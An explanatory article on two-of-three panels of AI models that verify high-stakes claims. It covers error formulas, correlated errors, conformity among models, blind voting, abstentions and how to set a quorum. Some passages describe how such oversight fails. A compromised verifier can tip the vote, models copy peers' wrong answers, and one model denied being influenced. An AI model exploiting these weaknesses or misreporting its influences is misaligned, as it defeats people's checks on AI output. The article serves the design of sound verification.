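# Two-of-three verification of high-stakes claims by AI: thresholds, shared errors and collusion

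## What a two-of-three check is and what it promises

A two-of-three check is a way to decide whether to act on a statement that nobody can easily confirm. Three verifiers examine the statement separately, and it passes only if at least two judge it true. Engineers have built this rule into computers since the 1950s. More recently, researchers and companies have begun to use it, or looser versions of it, with language models, the programs behind AI assistants. Several models check a claim made by another model or a person.

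### One claim, three votes

Suppose a company is about to release a change to the software that handles its customer accounts. Before the release, someone has to confirm that nobody outside the company will be able to read customer data. If that claim is false, strangers could be reading names and addresses within hours. The company gives the changed code and its access rules to three AI models from three developers and asks each whether the claim is true, without showing any of them the others' answers.

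The first model traces the routes a request can take to the customer database, finds a login check on each one, and accepts. The second finds a diagnostic page that returns account records without a login, and rejects. The third accepts, so the release system counts two acceptances and the change goes live.

The statement about customer data is a *claim* because it is either true or false and a high-stakes action depends on it. Each model is a *verifier*, which examines the claim and votes to accept, reject or abstain. A conventional program or a person can also be a verifier. The three verifiers form a *panel*. The *quorum* is the number of accepting votes a claim needs, here two.

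Whether the panel was right depends on who can reach the diagnostic page. If the page responds only to machines on the company's own network, the second model raised a false alarm and the other two were right to overrule it. If the page is open to the internet, the panel accepted a false claim, which is called a *false acceptance*. The opposite mistake, a *false rejection*, is failing to accept a true claim, and here it would have delayed the release and wasted some engineering hours. A single verifier makes a false acceptance with probability *a* and a false rejection with probability *b*. A designer has to track the two rates separately because a leak usually does far more harm than a delay.

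### The error formula

The case for a panel rests on *independence*, which means that, given whether the claim is true, one verifier's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The definition takes the claim's truth as given so that it concerns only the verifiers' mistakes. Good verifiers agree most of the time because they are mostly right, and that agreement is harmless.

Take a false claim, and let each of three independent verifiers wrongly accept it with probability *p*. The panel goes wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two who err, and each has probability *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). All three err with probability *p*³. Adding these up gives the panel's error rate:

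3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 0.05 this is 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, about one seventh of the single verifier's rate. Out of 10,000 false claims, one verifier would let through 500 on average, and the panel would let through 72 or 73. In nearly all of the panel's errors, exactly two verifiers are wrong. All three are wrong together on about one in 8,000 false claims.

The same algebra applies to true claims. If no verifier abstains, the panel's false acceptance rate is 3*a*² − 2*a*³ and its false rejection rate is 3*b*² − 2*b*³, so a quorum of two reduces both error rates below those of a single verifier whenever *a* and *b* are below one half. A quorum of one or three lowers one error rate but raises the other.

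| One verifier's error rate | Panel's error rate | One verifier's rate divided by the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 33.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.00725 | 6.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 3.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.104 | 1.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.9 |

A two-of-three panel makes fewer errors than a single verifier only when each verifier is right more than half the time. Suppose each one errs independently with probability *p*. Adding two verifiers to one changes the result only when both vote against the first. They correct a wrong first vote with probability *p*(1 − *p*)² and overturn a right one with probability (1 − *p*)*p*². The error rate therefore falls by the difference, *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). This is positive below *p* = 0.5, zero at 0.5, and negative above it, where three verifiers do worse than one.

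The relevant *p* is the error rate on the claim being checked. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that this differs from a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. A verifier that errs on 5% of a test set may err on most of the hard items in it, and the bottom row of the table applies to claims like those.

### Why three and not two

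Old advice to sailors was to take one or three chronometers to sea, but never two. If two clocks show different times, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which. With a third clock to compare them against, the navigator usually can.

With only two verifiers, no voting rule can prevent a single faulty verifier from either blocking true claims or letting false ones through. If the company accepts a claim only when both verifiers accept it, a faulty verifier that always rejects can block every true claim. If one acceptance is enough, a faulty verifier that always accepts can let every false claim through. There is a similar tradeoff even when neither verifier is faulty. If two independent verifiers each err 5% of the time, requiring both to accept means that only 0.25% of false claims are accepted, but 9.75% of true claims are rejected, nearly double the rate for a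 single verifier.

With three verifiers and a quorum of two, one faulty verifier cannot change the result if the other two are both right. A majority vote needs five verifiers to outvote two faulty ones, and 2*f* + 1 to outvote *f*. Three is therefore the smallest panel that can correct a mistake as well as reveal one.

### From juries to circuits to language models

The mathematics behind a two-of-three check dates to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet asked how likely a majority is to reach the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the conditions of his theorem: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are independent and competent, meaning right more often than wrong. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If voters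 are wrong more often than right, larger groups do worse and a single voter does best. The two-of-three formula is Condorcet's result for three voters, the smallest group that can have a majority without being unanimous.

Computer engineers arrived at the same arithmetic while working on the problem of failing parts. John von Neumann lectured on the problem at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, under the title *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962), published in IBM's research journal, worked out the design in detail and credited von Neumann with the concept. In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the output that at least two of them share. If each module works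 with probability *R*, the trio works with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³, the same expression as before with successes in place of errors. NASA engineers later described triple modular redundancy as a popular scheme for spacecraft computers, which nobody can repair in flight.

Two points in the IBM analysis carry over to AI panels. First, redundancy helps only when the parts being copied are already reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that had to run for as long as its average time to failure. The probability that it would do so was only 0.37. By the formula, triplicating the whole machine would lower that to about 0.31. Dividing it into 60 small modules and triplicating each one would raise it to 0.95, because each small module is very reliable on its own. Second, the voting circuit can fail too, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated it along with the modules. A panel of AI models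 also has a vote counter, usually a short program, and a bug in it can make the panel's result wrong even when all three verifiers are right.

Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that modules fail independently. This is fairly plausible for parts that wear out, but much less so for language models, which mostly err because of what they learned or failed to learn.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested an early panel of three small language models, each from a different developer (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). The models marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, and their votes decided the panel's mark. On one set of questions, the panel's agreement with human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, a much larger model working alone. Kappa discounts agreement by chance and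 equals 1 when two markers always agree. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

This result supports panels more than it supports the formula. The panel's best single member scored 0.749 on the same questions, so voting added very little, and on another of the three sets the best member beat the panel, 0.873 to 0.867. Part of GPT-4's deficit also came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. Kappa isn't an error rate and the members differed in skill, so these figures don't test the sevenfold gain, but they show nothing close to it. The task was also easier than most high-stakes checks because the judges had a reference answer, which the company with the customer database doesn't have.

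### Who checks AI with AI today

Cross-checking one AI with another is now common in offices. In June, Databox (2026), which sells business analytics software, surveyed business users about how they verified AI output. The most common answer, at 37%, was putting the same question to a different AI. Only 23% had re-derived the numbers from the source data. In Britain, Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported on a survey by GWI, which sells audience data. The survey found that 56% of business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Both firms have something to sell, so the figures are best treated as rough indications, but they suggest that people consult a second model because the first has already given them bad answers.

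Software companies have turned the habit into products. In March, Microsoft announced two such features for Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). In Critique, the default, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Microsoft says in *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* that this makes the report "more reliable and easier to trust". Model Council, offered through an early-access programme, sends the same question to GPT and Claude at once, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. If the reports conflict, the user still has to find out which is wrong.

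Perplexity, an AI search company, has a product called Model Council that uses three models. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) describes how a further model reads the three answers and merges them into one. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents the product as a tool for high-stakes research and verification. But the merging model doesn't have to follow the majority, so its error can override three correct answers. The Dutch startup Vera uses a chain instead. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes how Claude writes an answer, GPT checks the facts, xAI's Grok challenges the reasoning and Perplexity looks up the sources. Vera's stated aim at launch is to eliminate hallucinations, meaning facts that a model has invented, but the article gives no error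 rates to support this promise.

As described, none of these products counts votes against a quorum, so the two-of-three formula doesn't apply to them. Researchers have come closer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a 2026 medical study, used three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to score the diagnoses that ten models produced for 300 patient records. This took more than 10,000 judgements, too many for a panel of doctors. The three judges scored each diagnosis without seeing which model had produced it, but the researchers averaged their scores instead of taking a vote, and calibrated the result against 300 scores from human experts. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does use votes, but its committees of models accept a generated database query only when every member agrees.

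### Agreement and truth

Suppose the three verifiers in the software example meet every condition, and each errs independently 5% of the time. Their votes will still split on about one claim in seven (1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³ = 0.1425), so a single dissenting vote is not a sign that the panel is faulty.

A split vote is still weak evidence. Sasahara and colleagues treat the margin of the vote as evidence. In their model, fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a 93.8% chance of a correct majority before anyone sees the votes, but only 84.5% if the vote is eight to six. In a two-to-one vote among three verifiers, one acceptance and one rejection cancel, which leaves a single vote. The majority is therefore wrong in 5% of such splits, the same error rate as one verifier working alone. The panel's advantage comes from its unanimous votes, where the formula predicts one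 wrong verdict for every 6,859 right ones. The company released its change on a two-to-one vote, so its evidence was no better than one model's verdict.

Unanimity would have looked far more convincing, but the figure of 6,859 comes from multiplying the three verifiers' odds of being right (19 × 19 × 19), which is valid only if their errors are independent. If all three models had relied on the same outdated access list, they would all have accepted. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

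Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), writing about human voters, call independence "notoriously violated" and conclude that the classical form of Condorcet's theorem does not apply. AI panels seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found substantial correlation between the errors of language-model judges, and the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) supplied about as much information as two independent ones. An adversary who controls one verifier also invalidates the calculation, because a false claim then needs only a mistake by one of the two honest verifiers to reach the quorum. Inferring an error rate of 3*p*² − 2*p*³ from the agreement of two verifiers is therefore valid only if the verifiers' errors are independent and none of the three is compromised.

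## Stating the claim and taking the votes

Two verifiers can vote the same way without having checked the same thing, or because one of them has seen the other's vote. A designer can prevent much of this by running every check in a fixed order:

1. Split the statement into claims, each of which is either true or false.
2. Fix the *evidence package*, the set of documents, data and instructions on which the verifiers will judge the claim.
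3. Send the claim and the package to all three verifiers and collect their votes, hiding each vote from the other two.
4. Count the acceptances against the quorum.
5. Record the claim, the package, the votes and each verifier's reasons.
6. Act if the claim has reached the quorum. If it hasn't, reject it or escalate, which means handing it to a person or a more thorough test.

### Wording the claim

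Suppose the software company had asked its three models whether "customer data is secure in this release". The first model takes this to mean that strangers can't get in, checks the logins and accepts. The second takes it to mean that the database is encrypted, finds that it is, and accepts. The third checks how many employees can read customer records, finds too many, and rejects. The release system counts two acceptances, although the two models accepted different claims. The count doesn't show that only one model checked each claim. If the first model overlooked an open diagnostic page, neither of the others was looking for one.

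A better wording would be: "In this build, no request from outside the company's network returns a customer record without a valid login." One counterexample would refute this, and two verifiers that accept it have accepted the same claim.

Researchers who build automated fact-checkers have worked on this step. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model to extract claims as complete declarative sentences, and criticises earlier methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming it is always resolvable. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to select the verifiable part of a sentence, add the context it needs to stand alone, identify how its parts relate, and then split it. The model may also stop early and answer "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized".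 A panel needs the same options, because a statement that nobody can make precise should go back to its author without a vote.

Voting separately on the parts of a compound statement can change the result. Suppose the statement is that a release exposes no customer data, loses no old records and can be reversed within an hour. If each verifier rejects a different part, every part passes two to one, although all three verifiers think the whole statement is false. Each objection may be a mistake that the other two votes correct, but the company needs all three parts to be true, so this pattern is a good reason to escalate. Separate votes also add false rejections. If each verifier independently errs 5% of the time, a panel wrongly rejects 0.725% of true claims, so a statement with five true parts fails about 3.6% of the time.

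### Fixing the evidence

Verifiers also need to judge the same version of the facts. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts the theory of fault-tolerant computing to panels of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. In its protocol, every verifier receives the same package, containing the system's state, the evidence and the policy to apply. Each request carries an identifier for the package and a digest of the proposed change, a short fingerprint that differs if the text differs. Votes count together only if both match. Otherwise, one model could approve Monday's code and another Tuesday's, and their votes would form a quorum for a version that only one of them had seen. If someone adds a document after the first vote, all three verifiers have to vote again.

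The alternative is to let each verifier search for its own evidence. That might make their errors more independent, but the order of search results can also influence their answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional worlds, with a search tool and a small collection of documents. In one experiment, the first page of results always held the same three documents, and the researchers changed only the order of two of them, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, too many responses were missing to tell. When the researchers supplied all the relevant evidence in full at the start, they detected an order effect in only one model.

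The two tasks weren't equally hard, since the searching models had only three tool calls and the documents were typically under twenty words long. The gap could be quite different with a real codebase. Still, the result supports giving verifiers the full documents rather than a search tool, although a false document in a shared package can mislead all three at once.

### Approving an answer or deriving it

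Asking verifiers to approve a stated answer is a yes/no question. If the claim is false, every verifier who errs votes to accept it, so any two errors are enough for it to pass. When the claim contains a specific value, the designer can reduce this risk by hiding the value from the verifiers.

Suppose the claim is that 412 accounts have administrator rights in the new release, and the true number is different. The company could show each model the figure and ask whether it is right. Or it could ask each model to count the accounts, and have a program compare the answers with 412. With the second method, a model that miscounts supports the false claim only if its count is exactly 412.

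Let each verifier err 5% of the time, with its wrong answers spread evenly over ten values, one of which is the claimed value. It then lands on the claimed value with probability 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005. Putting that into the two-of-three formula gives

3(0.005)² − 2(0.005)³ = 0.00007475

compared with 0.00725 for approval. Out of a million false claims, the panel would accept about 75 instead of 7,250. Spreading the errors over *m* values divides the false acceptance rate by roughly *m*², because two verifiers must both hit the same value. He and Yu draw a similar distinction: errors that scatter can stop a panel from reaching a decision, but only errors that concentrate on one result can certify something false.

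Deriving does not reduce false rejections, since any wrong answer counts against a true claim, and it may even increase them. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) argues that verifying an answer is easier than generating the correct one, because models did significantly better on mathematics problems when the prompt included the true answer for them to check. This is decent evidence that approval helps with true claims, but weak evidence about false ones, because a model that trusted whatever answer it saw would have improved too. The wrong answers in the same experiment were also easy to catch without a panel, since they were "1" and "2025" for every problem.

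Xiao and Yu tested more plausible suggestions by having the user offer a wrong hypothesis along with the question in some trials. Accuracy fell by 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not fall for Anthropic's Opus 5. Sol's searches also found evidence against the hypothesis less often, by 41 points, so part of the drop in accuracy came from where it searched. Two other models, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5, found the opposing evidence as often as they did without the hypothesis, but their accuracy still fell by 21 and 15 points. A neutral request to check a figure may sway a model less than a user's stated belief does, but hiding the figure removes the suggestion altogether.

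Telling a verifier to "work it out yourself" is a weaker safeguard than hiding the answer from it, because a verifier that can see the answer may still only inspect the candidate solution's steps. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorts verifiers' written reasoning by whether they solved the problem themselves or only inspected those steps.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a verifier's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. A widely shared misconception is both the most likely false claim and the most likely wrong answer for a verifier to derive. For example, the accounts table may have an outdated column that gives 412. If the claimant used that column, a verifier counting from scratch may well use it too. If half of a verifier's errors land on the claimed value, the panel's false acceptance rate is about 0.0018, roughly 25 times the rate for an even spread.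 If all of them do, the rate is back to 0.00725, and even that assumes that verifiers err independently, which they don't when they share a misconception.

Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models from four families as solvers and verifiers. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more likely it was to accept a wrong solution. *Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images and found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers hid who had written them. The verifiers in both experiments could see the answer, so neither experiment measures how often a verifier would reach the same answer without seeing it. But if a mistake looks right to a verifier, the verifier would probably make it too. Asking the verifier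 to derive its own answer therefore protects well against slips and against being swayed by the solver's answer, but poorly against shared misconceptions.

Derivation also helps little with claims that something doesn't exist. If the company asks each model to list every way to reach customer data without a login, every model that misses the diagnostic page returns the same empty list, which supports the claim. Derivation works best for amounts, dates and names, and the designer has to set the format and tolerance in advance so that the program can determine whether "about 400" matches 412.

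### Hiding the votes

Language models change their answers when they see what others have answered. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests this in 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered questions alone, then answered them again after being told that other models had given a different answer. The other models' answers were scripted. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one in the script.

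| Question set | One wrong peer | Four unanimous wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general multiple choice) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (hard science multiple choice) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. When models abandoned an answer, they switched to exactly the peers' answer between 84% and 89% of the time, which suggests they weren't just unsettled by the second question.

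Even the smallest of these rates would noticeably raise a panel's false acceptance rate. Suppose the second verifier sees the first one's vote and, when that vote is a wrong acceptance, switches 11.2% of its own correct rejections to acceptances. After a wrong first vote, it accepts a false claim with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.112 = 0.156 instead of 0.05. With a blind third verifier, the panel's false acceptance rate rises from 0.725% to about 1%, even if the second verifier never errs when the first is right. At GPQA's rate of 36.5%, it rises to about 2.1%. Switching rates on exam questions may not carry over to votes on claims, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

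The way peers are labelled also affects how often a model adopts their wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when a label put them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in another group. Assigning the peers to "Group Green" and the model to "Group Blue" was enough to cut the rate to 4.2%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7%.

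Both experiments used open-weight models, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models in its tests also conformed. They conformed strongly when the suggested answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far off. This is a problem for a panel, which most needs to catch plausible mistakes.

Verifiers should not see each other's votes, because asking them whether they were influenced is not a reliable check. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Qwen2-72B tended to deny any influence, and in one case a model reasoned correctly but still chose a wrong answer.

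Blind voting also prevents models from correcting their votes using what the others found. In the release example, only the second model found the diagnostic page, and the other two might have changed their votes had they known about it. Hussain and Nielbo also found that when four peers were right and the model had been wrong, it adopted their answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU. They tested five instructions meant to make models resist wrong peers, and each one that clearly worked also made models less likely to accept correct answers. The strongest published method preserved 7.9 points more of the correct answers but lost 15.3 points of the corrections. Reasoning through the question before answering improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of correct ones, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where the models could work out the answer for themselves.

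The company should collect sealed votes before sharing any findings. If it then shows the diagnostic page to all three models, it has changed the evidence package, and their new votes belong to a second round. The company should keep both rounds on record, because the first contains the only votes that the models cast without seeing each other's work.

### Missing votes and split votes

A verifier may abstain because the evidence doesn't settle the claim, time out, or return something the vote counter can't read. He and Yu treat all three as unusable support, which neither counts towards the threshold nor lowers it. A missing vote therefore can't help a false claim pass, though it can delay a true one.

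Programmers can easily make the mistake of requiring only a majority of the votes that arrive. If two verifiers time out, the third decides alone, and the false acceptance rate is 5%, about seven times the rate the company expects. A counter that accepts a claim on half the votes received is worse. With one verifier missing, a single acceptance is enough, and at least one of two independent verifiers will accept a false claim 9.75% of the time. An outage at one provider can remove two verifiers at once, and the final "accepted" result would not show that their votes were missing.

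Abstentions can shrink a panel just as effectively. In Xiao and Yu's experiment on the order of search results, GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials and Opus 5 in 3%. If a counter ignored abstentions, a panel containing both would often be a panel without GLM-5. For a quorum of two, a designer could set these rules in advance:

| Votes | Quorum reached? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Three acceptances | Yes | Act |
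| Two acceptances, one rejection | Yes | Act, or escalate if the stakes require it |
| Two acceptances, one missing vote or abstention | Yes | Act, and record why the third vote is absent |
| One acceptance, one rejection, one missing vote | No | Retry the missing vote on the same package, then escalate |
| One acceptance, one rejection, one abstention | No | Escalate, probably for more evidence |
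| One acceptance, two missing votes | No | Retry both |
| Two or three rejections | No | Reject |

The record should distinguish a claim that verifiers rejected from one that did not get enough votes. Rejection is evidence that the claim is false, but a shortage of votes may only mean that a server was slow. If a verifier stays unavailable, the designer should have named its replacement beforehand, since choosing one after seeing the other votes would let someone pick the result.

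*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats abstention as part of selective prediction, where researchers judge a rule by its error rate on the cases it answers. Comparing panels on that measure also requires knowing what share of cases each one answered, because a panel can achieve a low error rate by declining every difficult case.

A two-to-one acceptance is no stronger evidence than one verifier's vote to accept. Whether the company should act on it depends on how much harm would come from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, and on what the dissenter wrote. If the dissenter names a specific page, an engineer could find out in minutes whether that page is open to the internet.

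### Calling the third verifier only on a split

When the first two verifiers agree, the third can't change the result, so a designer can call the third only when the first two disagree. If each verifier independently makes errors on 5% of claims, the first two disagree on 9.5% of them. The average check then needs 2.095 votes instead of three, about 30% fewer. However, the company never learns when the third verifier would have disagreed with the other two.

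The decisions match those of three simultaneous votes only if the third verifier votes blind, on the same package and instructions as the others. It shouldn't even learn that there has been a split. Let *t* be the probability that the third verifier accepts a false claim on which the others have split. The panel's false acceptance rate is then

0.0025 + 0.095*t*

With *t* = 0.05, the overall error rate is again 0.00725. If seeing the two conflicting votes makes the third verifier guess at random, *t* is 0.5 and the overall rate is 0.05, the same as for a single verifier. An arbiter who reads both sides' reasons might do better than a blind one, but that is a different procedure, and a designer would have to measure its error rate on split cases before relying on it.

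Breast screening has used this arrangement on a large scale. In Britain, two readers examine each set of mammograms, and disagreements go to arbitration. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 cases in north-east Scotland, where the third reader sees both earlier assessments and the second reader could choose to look at the first's. The service is therefore not equivalent to three blind votes. Second readers also agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves.

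*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not, across 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, blinding made no difference. If a second reader copies a recall decision, there is no disagreement to trigger arbitration, so the third reader never sees the case. An AI panel that calls its third verifier only when the first two disagree has the same weakness.

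It is less clear that this harms patients. Among women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blind and 20.6% where the second reader was not, but cancer detection rates were similar. Some of the difference probably came from the screening centres themselves, since first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to see. de Vries and colleagues found no significant link between how often readers agreed and how many cancers they detected. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite did find a benefit from blinding. In a programme without arbitration, blind double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, also from the Netherlands, a second blind reading raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000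 screens, but it also raised recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. Together, the screening studies are fairly convincing evidence that readers influence each other, but much weaker evidence of how much this reduces accuracy.

### Two human confirmations in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a related rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Paragraph 5 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page forbids organisations that use such a system from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

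The quorum here is two out of two, so either person can block an action. But both start from a match the system has proposed, so they are approving an answer rather than deriving one. The paragraph doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's conclusion. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An organisation that wants two independent confirmations will have to make its own rule that the second person can't see the first one's conclusion.

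The requirement will apply to this class of system from 2 December 2027, under the EU's amending regulation of July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

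## Choosing how many verifiers must agree

The AI Act's rule of two confirmations out of two is stricter than two out of three, and a designer could choose many other quorums. A designer who knows *a* and *b* for the verifiers can calculate both error rates for each quorum. The calculations here assume that verifiers err independently. Shared errors would usually make false acceptances more common than calculated.

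### Error rates for each quorum

Suppose *n* verifiers vote and the quorum is *k*. The panel accepts a false claim if at least *k* of them err. It fails to accept a true claim if at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them reject it, because fewer than *k* acceptances then remain. With C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to pick *i* verifiers out of *n*, the two error rates are:

False acceptance = sum of C(*n*, *i*) *a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*

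False rejection = sum of C(*n*, *i*) *b*ⁱ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

For *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, both sums reduce to the majority formula. A more elaborate way of combining the votes wouldn't help if the verifiers are independent and have identical error rates. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) studies networks of sensors that each report yes or no, and identifies a quorum as the best rule under those conditions.

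The table uses verifiers that each accept 5% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones.

| Quorum | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One of three | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| Two of two | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.028 |
| Three of three | 0.000125 | 0.271 |
| Three of five | 0.00116 | 0.0086 |
| Four of five | 0.00003 | 0.081 |

A company that already requires two acceptances out of two might add a third verifier as an extra safeguard. If it leaves the quorum at two, false acceptances nearly triple, from 250 to 725 in every 100,000 false claims, because three pairs of verifiers can wrongly accept a claim together instead of one. The exact ratio is 3 − 2*a*, or 2.9 here. The third verifier does reduce false rejections, from 19% to 2.8%.

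When one member of a two-of-three panel is offline, both remaining members must agree to accept a claim. The company's panel would then reject nearly one true claim in five until the third member came back.

The company has to pay for more votes to lower both error rates at once. Three of five beats two of three on both rates, and so does four of five against two of two. Requiring unanimity rejects many more correct claims as the panel grows. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests "pessimistic voting", which rejects a solution if any of 16 judgements goes against it. If each judgement independently rejected 10% of correct solutions, this rule would reject 81% of them.

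A system can also keep the same quorum but make each verifier stricter, for example by counting an acceptance only when the model states high confidence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, suggests that this often achieves little. The models' stated confidences clustered at a few values, so moving the cut-off hardly changed the results. The best cut-off improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than 0.35 percentage points over the default for seven of eight tools. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8.22 points, but its false-positive rate rose to 34.3%.

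### The share of false claims

Someone about to act on an accepted claim needs to know the chance that it is false. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that the panel accepts a claim that is false. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from a similar measure it calls "trust", the probability that an answer is correct given that the ensemble agrees on it.

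This depends on how many of the submitted claims are false. If that share is *s*, the false share of accepted claims is

*s* × FA ÷ [*s* × FA + (1 − *s*) × (1 − FR)]

where FA and FR are the panel's false acceptance and false rejection rates. Under two of three, with 10% of submissions false, this is 0.000725 ÷ (0.000725 + 0.8748), or about 0.08%. With 90% false, it is about 6.3%.

| Quorum | 10% of submissions false | 50% false | 90% false |
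|---|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 0.61% | 5.3% | 33% |
| Two of two | 0.03% | 0.31% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 0.08% | 0.74% | 6.3% |
| Three of three | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.15% |

The verifiers are equally good in every column. A company could therefore install a panel, test it thoroughly, and later find that far more of its accepted claims are false because a new code-writing agent submits worse work. A simple automatic test that removes bad builds before the vote would reduce the share of accepted claims that are false, provided that the remaining false claims are no harder to catch.

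### Setting the quorum from costs

Let a false acceptance cost *L* times as much as a false rejection. Measured in false rejections, the expected cost of errors per submission is

*s* × FA × *L* + (1 − *s*) × FR

With 10% of submissions false, the expected loss per submission is 0.000725*L* + 0.0252 for two of three and 0.0000125*L* + 0.2439 for three of three. Three of three has the lower expected loss only if *L* is above about 307, meaning that a false acceptance does more than about 307 times as much harm as a false rejection.

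The two rules differ only on claims with two acceptances and one rejection, so the choice depends on how likely such a claim is to be true. A verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. It rejects 10% of true claims and 95% of false ones, so each rejection divides the odds by 9.5. Two acceptances and one rejection therefore multiply the odds by 18 × 18 ÷ 9.5 = 34.1, raising them from nine to one before the vote to about 307 to one.

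Accepting is worthwhile whenever the odds that the claim is true exceed *L*. Applied to every possible vote count, this gives the cheapest quorum for a panel of three:

| Share of submissions that are false | Two of three is cheapest if *L* is between | Three of three is cheapest if *L* is between | Even three acceptances are too few if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 and 307 | 307 and 52,488 | 52,488 |
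| 50% | 0.2 and 34 | 34 and 5,832 | 5,832 |
| 90% | 0.02 and 3.8 | 3.8 and 648 | 648 |

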